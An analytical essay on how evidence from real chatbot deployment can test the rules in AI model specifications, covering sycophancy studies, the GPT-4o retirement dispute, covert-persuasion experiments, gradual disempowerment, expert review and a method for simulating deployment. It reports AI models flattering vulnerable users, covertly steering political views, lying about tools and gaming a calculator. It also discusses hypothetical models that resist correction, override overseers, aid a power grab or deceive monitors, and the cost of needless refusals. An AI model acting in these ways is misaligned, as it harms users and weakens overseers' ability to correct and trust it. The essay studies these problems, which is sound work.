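| Of these, doing well after a year | 40 (80%) | 42 (60%) |
| Users who don't feel supported | 50 | 30 |
| Of these, doing well after a year | 20 (40%) | 12 (40%) |
| Total doing well after a year | 60 | 54 |

With either model, users who feel supported are more likely to do well. A company that knew only the old model's results would predict that 68 of the new model's 100 users would do well (80% of the 70 who feel supported plus 40% of the 30 who don't), but only 54 do. The new model makes more people feel supported, but perhaps by flattering them until they neglect their friends, so feeling supported is weaker evidence that a user will do well than it was with the old model.

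The paradox can also arise when the gains and losses fall on different people. A model might please 90 users who would have been fine anyway and alienate 10 who badly needed support. The average surrogate would rise, but the only users whose long-run outcomes changed would be worse off.

In the late 1980s the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, on the reasonable theory that such heartbeats predicted death. With two of the drugs, patients died at more than twice the rate of those who took a placebo.

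One possible surrogate for chatbots, based on Ibrahim and colleagues' data, is the gap between how well people feel understood by other humans and by the chatbot. The gap was 0.56 points in the neutral group and 0.13 in the sycophantic group. In a statistical analysis, this narrowing accounted for 41% of the effect on social satisfaction. The remaining effect was not statistically significant, but it was more than half of the total, so the measure may not satisfy Prentice's condition. The researchers also measured the gap during the same three weeks as satisfaction, so they have not shown that it predicts later outcomes.

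Someone has to wait for the late outcome at least once to find out whether a surrogate predicts it. A developer that did so would then have to decide how far the result applied to its newer models. It would also have to avoid training on the surrogate, because training could make the surrogate unreliable, as it can with a rating.

### When a fast rollback is enough

Companies don't need to wait for slow evidence when a failure is visible immediately, as HH's flattery was. If a model's harm accumulates at a steady rate, withdrawing the model after five days instead of 120 avoids about 96% of the harm. Companies that can reverse an update this quickly may reasonably release models with less advance proof than a drug maker needs, because a drug maker can't switch every patient back to an earlier product overnight.

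A developer can also act before it knows the cause of a problem. OpenAI curbed HH's flattery before it had explained the cause, and it replaced GPT-4o with a less validating model when lawsuits over GPT-4o's effects on its users were only beginning. Evidence can be strong enough to justify restoring an earlier model even if it is too weak to win a lawsuit or settle whether a rule is wrong.

But a rollback needs a clear trigger, and a slow harm may not provide one until the model has been in use for months. A rollback also needs a safe version to return to, and GG was not safe. ChatGPT continued to act as what Hill and Valentino-DeVries call a "yes-man echo chamber" for some people through the spring and summer. And a rollback cannot undo the harm to a user who has already lost savings, a marriage or a child.

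Some of the delay in 2025 was avoidable. Nobody could have known in March what a year of daily use would do to people, because GG was not yet a month old. But OpenAI could draw on Replika's experience and the emails to its own chief executive, and it could have begun searching conversations for signs of distress that spring. Before the Raines sued, a search could have shown the company how many users were in distress, though it would not have proved that ChatGPT was the cause.

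## Which effects on society escape measurements of individual users?

OpenAI's search of conversations for signs of distress would have covered only people who use ChatGPT, even if it had begun earlier. A conversation can also affect people who take no part in it. And many conversations together can change things that no single user could notice, such as the range of opinions in a country.

### People outside the conversation

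When someone asks a chatbot who was right in a quarrel with a sister, the user can rate the reply but the sister can't, even though she may never receive an apology. Cheng and colleagues found that flattering advice made people less willing to make amends. Their sycophantic model was also significantly less likely than the model they compared it with to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view. The researchers did not interview the other parties, so they could only infer the harm to them from what participants said they intended to do.

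User ratings are biased against rules that protect people other than the user. If a model refuses to help a user deceive a business partner, the user may give it a thumbs-down, but the partner never learns of the attempt and so doesn't rate the model. The developer's data then include the user's dissatisfaction but not the benefit to the partner.

### A loss that both groups share

An A/B test assumes that one user's treatment does not affect another user's result. Statisticians call such an effect interference. A company usually wants to know the global treatment effect, which *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) defines as the difference between giving everyone the new version and giving everyone the old one. An A/B test instead compares two groups of people who live alongside each other and can affect each other's results.

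Suppose a chatbot starts writing job applications in a polished new style. Each applicant who uses it gains 1, because the application stands out. But as the style spreads, employers come to distrust applications in general, and everyone loses 3 times the share of the population that uses it. (The numbers are invented.)

| Share using the new style | Result for users of the style | Result for everyone else | Difference |
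|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +0.97 | −0.03 | 1 |
| 10% | +0.70 | −0.30 | 1 |
| 50% | −0.50 | −1.50 | 1 |
| 100% | −2.00 | (nobody left) | (no comparison) |

A test on 1% of the population shows a gain of 1, but a full release leaves everyone 2 worse off than before. The test misses the loss because the loss falls equally on both groups and cancels out when the company subtracts one result from the other. A larger test would miss it too, since at 50% the difference between the groups is still 1, even though both are worse off than before. In a 1% test, comparing the control group with its own past would not reveal the loss either, because that group has lost only 0.03, which is too little to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations.

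Users' choices would not reveal the problem either. Each applicant is better off by 1 with the new style whatever other people do, so applicants would keep choosing it and rating it highly. Interference can also make a test understate a benefit. If a chatbot taught enough people to recognise scams, scamming might become unprofitable, and the control group would benefit too.

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, found a real case of this kind in social media. They offered more than 1,000 American college students money to deactivate their accounts for four weeks, and asked the students how they valued a deactivation by all participating students at their university.

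| Average among active users | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to deactivate alone | $55 | $47 |
| Amount they would pay for everyone, themselves included, to deactivate | $24 | $6 |

According to a summary of *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, participants without accounts would have paid $67 for others to leave TikTok and $39 for them to leave Instagram. In the same exercise with map apps, users wanted the apps to exist, so a general dislike of technology does not explain the result. But only about half of the students who began the surveys agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and the most common reason they gave for staying on the platforms was fear of missing out, which chatbots probably cause less of. The study shows that people can value a product individually and still wish it did not exist, but not that they feel this way about ChatGPT.

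Interference can also occur through the software. If both versions of a chatbot learn from one pool of ratings, users' ratings of a flattering version will affect the other version too. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), a field experiment on a video platform, argues that this problem was minor there, partly because only 10% of users received the treatment and it altered about 0.25% of their daily recommendations. Keeping a test small limits contamination, but it also means that any effect on society has barely begun when the test ends.

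### Writing that grows more alike

Similarity is a property of a collection of texts, so rating texts one at a time can't measure it. In 2023 the petition website Change.org introduced an AI tool that drafts a petition from a short description. Writers in the United States, Britain and Canada had full access eleven weeks before writers in Australia. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) compared how petitions changed in those three countries and in Australia over the same weeks, which removes any trend common to all four.

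The average similarity between petitions rose by 0.056 (23%) from a starting value of 0.240. Independent raters judged petitions written with access to the tool to be better written and more persuasive. But the share of petitions that received a comment within 30 days fell by 2.5 percentage points, a change that was not statistically significant.

Before the tool arrived, better-written petitions were more likely to succeed. Afterwards this relationship weakened or reversed, which would make sense if good writing had helped mainly by making a petition stand out. Corpus and colleagues suggest other explanations that their data cannot rule out: the tool's drafts may lack local substance, readers may suspect AI, and people who put less effort into writing a petition may do less to promote it.

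The rise in similarity is well established for this one tool, which used a single model and a single set of instructions. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of papers from a conference on human-computer interaction, summarises an experiment that also found this effect in stories: ideas from a model improved individual stories but made them more similar to one another. In *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) warn that reliance on the same few models could standardise how people reason and so weaken collective intelligence, though they support this last step more by argument than by demonstration.

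A specification's rules on feedback and writing help may affect how similar people's writing becomes. In OpenAI's haiku example, the compliant reply suggests adding a sensory detail. That may be good advice for one poet, but if a model gives it to a million poets, their poems may become more alike even as they improve. A developer could test a rule that told the model to preserve the user's own phrasing by running an A/B test and measuring how similar the texts are within each arm. Any effect on similarity would appear as a difference between the arms. The test would still not measure how readers respond once most of what they read sounds alike.

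### Shifts in political opinion

In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. A company could steer its users in ways that are much harder to notice. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes a principle that models should avoid "steering users with an agenda".

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested what breaking such a rule might do. The study recruited 3,160 registered voters from three American states to use a purpose-built assistant. For eight weeks, one group's assistant argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever it could do so naturally in a conversation. The other participants had an unmodified assistant, and some of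 them finished with one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitudes, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The covert effect was small partly because the assistant raised the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten participants in the covert group never encountered it. Even those who did encounter the argument moved by only an estimated 0.068 standard deviations, far less than participants moved after the overt conversation. The third of participants whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings for the argument heard it more than twice as often as the third with the fewest, but were no more persuaded. Velez and colleagues suggest that a brief mention in a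 conversation about something else is much weaker than a sustained argument.

Participants in the covert group became slightly more likely to call the assistant biased and less willing to recommend it, but they sent about as many messages as the control group, so a company that tracked only usage would have missed the change.

These results should reduce the fear that a company could quietly convert its users by changing an instruction, but they do not rule out a politically important effect. If half of all voters used such an assistant and their support for a proposal fell by 1 point, total support would fall by half a point, enough to turn a 50.4% victory into a defeat. The estimate of 1 point had a 95% confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7, so the true figure could be zero. A similar experiment would need roughly 37,000 participants, instead of the 2,566 in that comparison, to have an 80%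 chance of detecting a 1-point shift.

The experiment shows that a chatbot can change opinions in an open argument, and it suggests that covert steering is much weaker. The claim that ordinary chatbots are shifting national opinion remains a conjecture. Velez and colleagues studied scattered individuals, so they could not observe what happens when persuaded users repeat the arguments to friends or when politicians respond to them. Their comparison of a partisan assistant with an unmodified one is evidence about the harm from breaking a neutrality rule, but not about whether neutrality serves the public better than, say, a rule telling the model to state plainly which side has the better evidence. To compare those two rules, researchers would have to track how accurate and how varied people's beliefs became in communities that used each kind of model.

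### Turning to a chatbot instead of a friend

OpenAI's rule on respecting real-world ties covers relationships with the model that weaken a user's desire for human ones. Some evidence suggests that flattery can do this. In an experiment with 592 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that one conversation with a sycophantic model, compared with a neutral one, raised the effort participants expected to need to make a friend, relative or partner understand them by 0.18 standard deviations. Participants also felt more strongly that they had already talked the matter through enough. If they then said nothing to a friend, the friend would not know that they had missed a chance to be confided in.

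Ordinary usefulness may have a similar effect. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for two weeks or one day. Most of them used ChatGPT mainly for productivity. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group, and in-person contact rose by 0.18 more. Among the 442 people who answered a follow-up survey two weeks after the study ended, the gap in loneliness was 0.16. Some participants said they had asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas instead.

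The experiment has weaknesses. Participants knew they had given up AI and may have expected to become more sociable. Those in the two-week group could earn an $80 bonus for complying, compared with $5.71 in the one-day group. About 14% of the two-week group and 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey. Zhao and colleagues found no significant change in participants' emotional state. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports observational evidence consistent with the experiment. Heavier social use of chatbots was associated with less time spent with people in person, which was in turn associated with lower well-being. But people who are losing touch with friends may also turn to chatbots for company.

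The evidence moderately supports an effect on individual users but only suggests a general weakening of human advice. Each person in the deactivation experiment gave up AI while most of their friends presumably kept it. If everyone gave it up, the effect might be larger because people would need one another's help more, or smaller if friends grew tired of the questions. The researchers did not survey the relatives and colleagues whom participants turned to.

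If the finding holds, a model could fully follow OpenAI's rule and still reduce human contact, because asking for a recipe involves no emotional bond. A developer that wanted to prevent this would need a different rule, perhaps one encouraging the model to mention when a colleague might know more. Evidence for or against such a rule would have to include the colleague's experience as well as the user's.

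### Gradual loss of human influence

Sharma and colleagues looked for disempowerment within single conversations with Claude. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a loss of influence that could happen even if no single conversation did any harm. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work and thought. For instance, a government funded by taxes on its citizens' labour has a reason to educate them and keep their cooperation.

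If AI replaced most human labour, that reason would weaken. Firms that insisted on human decisions would lose to firms that did not. Remedies in one area could create problems in another. For example, a state that supported people who had lost their jobs would protect their incomes, but it would depend less on them and they would depend more on it. Kulveit and colleagues think these pressures could reinforce one another until humans permanently lost control of their institutions, which could lead to extinction.

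They also say this drift could occur even if every AI system follows its specification. Suppose a purchasing manager lets a model choose suppliers, gets better prices and rates the model highly. Every competitor does the same. As in the job-application example, each gains, and everyone shares any loss. Anthropic instructs Claude in its constitution not to undermine legitimate human oversight, and OpenAI now lists human agency among the values in its Model Spec. Models could comply with both in every conversation while managers willingly handed over one decision after another.

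Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario includes only feedback that makes matters worse. People interpret what is happening to them, organise and resist, and conflicts over past technologies have changed how those technologies developed. This is a good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth or inevitable, but it does not show that resistance would succeed. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but expect competition between firms and between states to wear it down.

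The scenario is an argument about the future, and no study has shown it happening. Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators to watch, including AI's share of economic output, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and the complexity of legislation. A rise in these indicators would show that institutions were relying more on AI, but not that people had lost influence, because a manager who delegates routine choices may have more control over the important ones. Kulveit and colleagues list how to distinguish helpful assistance from harmful displacement as an open research question.

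### What could detect these effects, and at what price?

A company can release a model region by region and compare whole populations, as the Change.org study did by accident. This comparison captures losses that people in a region share, but some places have to wait for the product, and the company has a few dozen countries to compare instead of millions of users. *Differences-in-Neighbors for Network Interference in Experiments* (2025) explains that larger clusters reduce the bias from interference but make the estimate less precise.

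Some of the effect will also cross borders. In the job applications example, suppose the new style is released in only one of two equally large regions. If 80% of each person's loss of 3 depends on their own region and 20% on the other, people in the release region end up at 1 − 2.4 = −1.4 and people in the other at −0.6. Comparing the regions correctly shows harm, but it shows a loss of only 0.8 per person, less than half the loss of 2 that would follow a release in both. An election or recession in one region could distort the result further. Testing a neutrality rule this way would also require a company to give one country a model it believed to be less neutral, which would be hard to defend.

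Natural experiments cost researchers much less, because somebody else has already created the difference. *Beyond Code* (2025) used Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT to study software development. But researchers cannot choose when a ban starts or how long it lasts, and some people evade it with a virtual private network, which disguises their location. If 30% of users did so, a true effect of 10 would be measured as 7. A ban also removes the entire product, so it cannot show which of a model's rules caused an effect.

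Surveys of the general population include people who never use a chatbot, among them relatives and colleagues of people who do. A survey would need about 39,000 respondents in each of two rounds to have an 80% chance of detecting a change from 50% to 51% in the share of people who hold some opinion. Even then, other events between the rounds could explain the change, unless the survey also covered comparable places where the model was not yet available.

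Researchers could also pay whole communities to stop using AI together. At the $40 a week that Zhao and colleagues offered, paying two-thirds of the students at a 20,000-student university to stop for two weeks would cost about $1.07 million. That would cover only one university, and the researchers would need several, along with similar universities for comparison. The payments and publicity could themselves change how students behaved.

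None of these methods is likely to settle the dispute over gradual disempowerment. Countries that trade and compete would all be under pressure to adopt AI, so researchers would have no unaffected country for comparison. And if the loss of influence is as hard to reverse as Kulveit and colleagues fear, conclusive evidence would arrive too late to act on.

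## Can outcomes settle a disagreement about what a specification should say?

Even conclusive evidence about a model's effects would not settle some disagreements, because people can agree about what a model did to its users and still disagree about whether it should have done it. Something like this happened after OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.

### A safer model that many users disliked

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy at the launch. Users protested on X under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days OpenAI let paying customers select GPT-4o again. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 of these posts from nine days that August. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as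 a companion, and about 13% described relying on it for practical purposes such as creative work. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they can't show how most users felt.

Experts who tested GPT-5 mostly saw an improvement. The Stanford psychiatrists preferred its handling of mental health to GPT-4o's, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that an MIT lab also found it significantly better in simulated crises, though it still faltered when users said they felt addicted to chatbots. But in October Common Sense Media (2025) rated ChatGPT "High Risk" for teenagers, partly because its alerts to parents about self-harm often arrived more than 24 hours late.

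OpenAI then tried to win back the users who found GPT-5 cold. In mid-October Sam Altman wrote that ChatGPT could be friendlier again because the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", and customers gained a choice of personalities. That month Nick Turley told staff that the safer ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users, and he declared a "Code Orange" over competitive pressure. Regardless of what the psychiatrists had found, GPT-5's coldness was a defect when judged by the company's goal of 5% more daily users.

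OpenAI (2026) announced in January that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that newer models now offered the warmth and customisation people had asked for, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure is weaker evidence of indifference than it looks. OpenAI did not say whether it counted free users, who could not select GPT-4o. Wu adds that since September the company had been switching some emotional conversations to other models, whichever model the user had picked. ChatGPT also has hundreds of millions of users, so 0.1% is still hundreds of thousands of people.

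*#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) called GPT-4o's retirement a "calculated breach of trust". Some users tried to build replicas (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*). The campaign was still going in October 2026, according to 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) ("Eight months after its removal, the campaign to save GPT-4o is still going"). By then, one supporter had proposed that OpenAI publish the model's weights so that the company wouldn't have to keep running it.

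Almost everyone in this dispute could accept the other side's evidence and still disagree. Someone who cared most about protecting vulnerable people could call GPT-5 a success, while someone who cared most about comfort could call it a failure. A third group objected mainly to losing a choice. Among the 31 posts in Lai's sample with the most coercive language, such as "forced", 51.6% also referred to rights, compared with 14.9% of posts that mentioned little or no loss of choice. Grief and betrayal were about equally common in both sets of posts. The 51.6% figure is rough because it comes from only 31 posts, but it suggests that a warmer GPT-5 would not have satisfied everyone.

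### Why an outcome needs a standard

Concluding "the rule is wrong" from "users found the model colder" requires a further premise about how much warmth matters. The philosopher David Hume made the general point in 1740, when he objected to writers who moved from claims about what is to claims about what ought to be without explaining the step.

OpenAI accepts a version of this in its March 2026 account of the Model Spec, where it considers whether a sufficiently capable model could work out the right behaviour from a goal such as "be helpful and safe". OpenAI answers that intelligence can often replace detailed rules in mathematics, but that in ethics "intelligence alone does not tell you what tradeoffs to make". Data does not settle those tradeoffs either, because a company that knew exactly how many people GPT-5 had protected and how many it had disappointed would still have to decide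 how to weigh one group against the other.

A study of the models in this dispute shows how much the weight given to each outcome can matter. In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) ran three OpenAI models through 14 scripted conversations about subjects such as grief, panic attacks and self-harm. An automated judge scored each reply from 1 to 10 on six qualities. GPT-5-mini, a small model from the GPT-5 family, scored higher than GPT-4o on recognising a crisis (9.20 against 8.41), but lower on avoiding advice that should come from a professional (9.28 against 9.70).

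Keeman and Keeman averaged the six scores, giving crisis detection a weight of 30% and advice safety 20%. The table shows this average recalculated with different weights for those two qualities and the same weights for the other four.

| Weight on crisis detection | Weight on advice safety | GPT-4o | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20% | 9.07 | 9.20 |
| 20% | 30% | 9.20 | 9.20 |
| 15% | 35% | 9.27 | 9.21 |

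The newer model leads in the first row, the two tie in the second, and the older model leads in the third. The differences are small, and the one in the first row is not statistically significant. A larger sample would make each average more precise, but a clinician would still have to choose which row to judge the models by. Keeman and Keeman justify their choice by arguing that missing a danger is the worst error in such conversations, which is a sensible judgement but did not come from the scores.

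Experts may not agree on the standard either. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab, praised GPT-5 for recommending specific steps for a user's symptoms instead of just suggesting a crisis line. Keeman and Keeman's scoring deducts points for advice that should come from a professional. The two groups tested different models in different conversations, so they might have agreed about any particular reply. Still, a rule that encouraged specific advice would probably do better by Vasan's standard than by Keeman and Keeman's.

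Letting users choose a personality avoids part of the problem, since each person can apply their own standard of warmth. But OpenAI still has to choose the default and decide how far users may move from it. The users most at risk from constant validation may be the most likely to choose the friendliest setting.

### Rules that ordinary use hardly tests

Some rules are meant for situations that have rarely or never arisen, such as developers trying to correct a powerful model that could resist, or a small group asking a model to help them seize power. Milder versions of the first situation are common, because users often tell models to stop. But the fact that a model stops writing an email when asked is little evidence of what it would do with more at stake.

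Suppose a model has a billion conversations, and in ten of them somebody who could really seize power asks for its help. The model refuses all ten. The earlier calculation for rare harms applies here with a sample of ten rather than a billion, so (1 − p)^10 = 0.05 and p ≈ 0.26. The true failure rate could be as high as about one in four, and the other 999,999,990 conversations barely help to narrow it. If nobody has ever made such a request, the absence of failures puts no upper limit on the failure rate.

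Ordinary use can make a valuable rule look harmful. Suppose a rule causes needless refusals that deprive users of 1 unit of benefit every year, but saves 200 units in any year when someone attempts to seize power. If that happens in 1% of years, the rule has a net benefit of 1 unit a year on average. But a given decade has about a 90% chance of containing no such attempt, and a company that looked only at outcomes would then see ten years of losses.

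*How important is the model spec if alignment fails?*, a set of rough notes from the research organisation Forethought, considers rules that might matter when training has failed to make a model follow its whole specification. An unambitious, risk-averse model would be less likely to attempt a takeover. But if a model did take over, people might want it to care about the scale of what it could achieve, and an unambitious model would not. The notes tentatively favour less ambition.

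They also describe possible side effects of a rule that seems obviously good. If a developer trains a model to lie to users who are planning a catastrophe, the model may get better at deceiving people in general. Monitors would also find it harder to tell a real takeover attempt from intended behaviour. Customer ratings would provide little evidence about either effect.

### Argument, public input and expert review

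A developer can use reasoned argument to take a risk into account before anything goes wrong. Forethought's *What should go in a model spec?* describes a hypothetical journalist who always does what seems most altruistic. When reporting on a dispute between a company and activists, the journalist might give the activists more space and a kinder framing. This would be unfair if the activists were wrong, and it would damage trust in journalism. If nobody could switch off a model's drive to do good, the model might make the same mistake.

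But good arguments can support opposite conclusions. Forethought describes two possible results if training gives a model such a drive only imperfectly. The model might still resemble a decent person, which would make the error less dangerous, or it might care enough about outcomes to override its human overseers. Choosing between these possibilities requires evidence about how training shapes models.

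Public input can show which trade-offs people outside a company would make. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a study of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each participant reviewed five to 20 prompts on subjects where the ideal reply is debatable. For each prompt, they ranked four replies, explained their ranking and scored criteria for a good answer. One reply came from GPT-4o, and the researchers generated the other three to cover a range of realistic opinions.

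OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same replies by applying the Model Spec. Participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time on average. If this figure counts pairs of replies, guessing would produce 50% agreement. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

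Researchers turned the gaps into proposed changes, both by hand and with an automated system. OpenAI adopted some of them after internal review. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI did not adopt the preference for tailored political content and deferred the one for erotica for adults. The reviewers had considered risks that a participant ranking single replies would not see, such as mass political manipulation. This was a reasonable ground for overruling the public, but it also means the company kept the final say.

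The 80% figure is encouraging but qualified. The model that applied the Model Spec had learned from human preference data, so some of the agreement may reflect that training rather than the Model Spec. All participants could read English. They judged each behaviour in isolation, so they did not, for example, weigh erotica against children's safety or emotional reliance. OpenAI also did not ask them whether the final proposals matched what they meant. In later work, OpenAI analysed participants' ratings of individual criteria from −10 to 10, which show how strongly people feel as well as what they prefer.

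An average can also conceal disagreement that no single default would resolve. *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* reports that the preferences of 15,000 people in five countries varied much more than the replies of 21 leading models. If people can rank only similar replies, their rankings can't show that they wanted something different. That is a good reason to generate deliberately varied replies, as OpenAI did.

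Experts can notice faults that most users and voters would miss. For Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025), Stanford psychiatrists helped test ChatGPT and three rivals on conversations in which a teenager's symptoms emerged gradually. The chatbots often did well in short exchanges but missed warning signs in longer ones, and the reviewers rated them "Unacceptable" for this use. The reviewers applied a duty of care, asking whether the user could be in danger and what reasonable steps would prevent harm. That standard suits teenagers in distress, but it doesn't account for an adult's freedom to take risks, so it could not have settled the argument over GPT-4o. The review did not measure long-term effects on teenagers' mental health.

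### Forethought's checklist

Forethought groups the reasons for including something in a specification into four categories. The last column of the table below suggests what kind of evidence could answer an example from each category.

| Category | An example of what to ask | What could help answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural usefulness | Would the rule benefit users and the public, now and in likely future settings? | Deployment evidence for the present, argument for the future |
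| Accountability and evaluability | Would two readers agree on which replies comply? | Asking two readers to rate the same replies |
| Coordination and common knowledge | Could people with very different worldviews accept the reasons for it? | Public consultation and debate |
| Trainability and LLM psychology | If training only partly succeeded, would the result still be acceptable? | Training experiments |

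Deployment evidence bears directly on only half of the first row. A rule can also be worth publishing for reasons unrelated to its effect on users. For example, a company might state that its model has no secret loyalty to the chief executive. Most models would have no such loyalty anyway, but an employee who discovered an attempt to train a model to have one could point to a broken public promise.

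The checklist is most useful for finding considerations that a developer has overlooked. By design, it leaves open how much each category should count, so it can't settle cases where the categories conflict. For example, a rule that a model must always accept correction could prevent a catastrophe, which counts heavily in its favour under the first category. But Forethought notes that such a rule may fit badly with the model's other values if the model reflects on them, which counts against it under the fourth.

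### Disputes about values that turn on facts

Evidence can still help in such disputes, because people who seem to disagree about values often disagree about what effects a rule will have. OpenAI reports that consensus on the Model Spec is often possible once staff write down the trade-offs precisely.

Suppose a more cautious rule would make 100,000 users unhappy and prevent an unknown number of mental health crises. One person would accept the rule if it prevented at least 100 crises, and another if it prevented at least 20.

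| Crises prevented | Person who requires 100 | Person who requires 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Rejects the rule | Rejects the rule |
| 50 | Rejects the rule | Accepts the rule |
| 500 | Accepts the rule | Accepts the rule |

If the first person expects 5 crises and the second expects 500, they will argue as though they had opposite values. Good evidence that the number is below 20 or above 100 would end the argument without changing either person's standard, but they would still disagree if it were between 20 and 100.

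The #Keep4o protesters also made a factual claim, that newer models had lost their empathy. Keeman and Keeman found no significant difference, with average empathy scores of 8.73 for GPT-4o and 8.83 for GPT-5-mini. If the same were true in ChatGPT, the two sides could have stopped arguing about empathy and discussed what had changed. But the test doesn't show that users were mistaken, because the researchers instructed every model to "be warm", which could have hidden a difference in default warmth. They also tested GPT-5-mini outside ChatGPT, not the main model that users had complained about.

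Even an appeal to autonomy usually depends on some facts. In October 2025, Altman announced that ChatGPT would offer erotic conversations to adults, writing, "We are not the elected moral police of the world", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. Hours earlier, OpenAI had introduced a council of outside experts to help define healthy interactions with AI, according to its *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025). OpenAI's advisers warned that erotic conversations could create unhealthy emotional attachments. Whatever one thinks of adult freedom, the plan also required telling adults from minors, and OpenAI's age-prediction system misclassified about one user in ten, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026).

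OpenAI shelved the plan indefinitely in March 2026. The advisers' warning was only one reason. Investors had seen little profit in the plan, and engineers had struggled to stop the models from producing illegal scenarios. The company said it would first conduct long-term research into the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment. Such research could show that the advisers' fears were exaggerated or that the harm was worse than expected. But if it found that one adult in a thousand became seriously dependent, OpenAI would still have to decide whether that risk justified withholding explicit chats from the other 999.

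## How can deployment evidence be made faster and clearer?

Research such as OpenAI's promised study of explicit chats is useful only if it measures the right thing and is finished while the company can still act on it. Deployment evidence has four defects. It arrives late (delay), mixes the effects of several causes (confounding), becomes unreliable once a company optimises for it (corruption), and leaves out some effects (blindness). Each remedy below addresses only some of these defects, and the most developed remedies mainly test conformance.

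| Remedy | Defects it addresses | What it can test |
|---|---|---|
| Replaying past conversations with a new model | Delay, confounding | Mostly conformance |
| Searching the text for contradictions | Delay | Whether a model can follow the specification at all |
| Comparing two versions of one rule | Confounding | Correctness |
| Long-term holdout groups | Confounding, blindness to slow effects | Correctness |
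| Asking users again later | Blindness to regret | Correctness |
| Writing predictions down in advance | Corruption | Either |
| Letting experts' objections stop a launch | Corruption, blindness | Either |
| Giving outsiders access to evidence | Corruption | Mostly conformance |

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), published in June, introduced a method called Deployment Simulation. It estimates how often a new model will misbehave before any user has met it. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

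1. Take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations from users who allow OpenAI to use their data, and remove identifying information.
2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages, which removes the old model's reply and everything that followed.
3. Have the candidate model write the next reply.
4. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before, then have an automated grader count each known kind.
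5. After the release, run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecasts.

The method reduces delay, because a simulation can estimate a model's rates of misbehaviour before launch. OpenAI measured GPT-5.4's real rates in the second and third weeks after its release. The method also reduces confounding, because the old and new models answer the same messages, so a change in who uses ChatGPT cannot explain a difference between them. Anthropic could use the same idea to investigate why troubling conversations with Claude became more common in mid-2025. If Claude Sonnet 4 gave more disempowering replies than its predecessor to the same messages, the new model would be at least partly responsible.

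Simple comparisons of misbehaviour rates before and after a release are less reliable than they look. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical misbehaviour varied more while a single model was in use than between one model and the next, although changes to the system prompt may explain some of this.

The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they registered 20 forecasts, one for each kind of undesired behaviour. Across the four releases, the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7 in 100,000. When a rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time. OpenAI's usual tests, which use deliberately difficult prompts, were right 54% of the time.

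The 92% figure is 12 of 13 cases across three releases, and the researchers made the forecasts for two of them retrospectively. It covers only nine kinds of prohibited content, because the usual tests offered no comparison for the rest. For all the tracked behaviours, the figure was 84%. The results were uneven, as some of the individual forecasts for GPT-5.4 show.

| Behaviour, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
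|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

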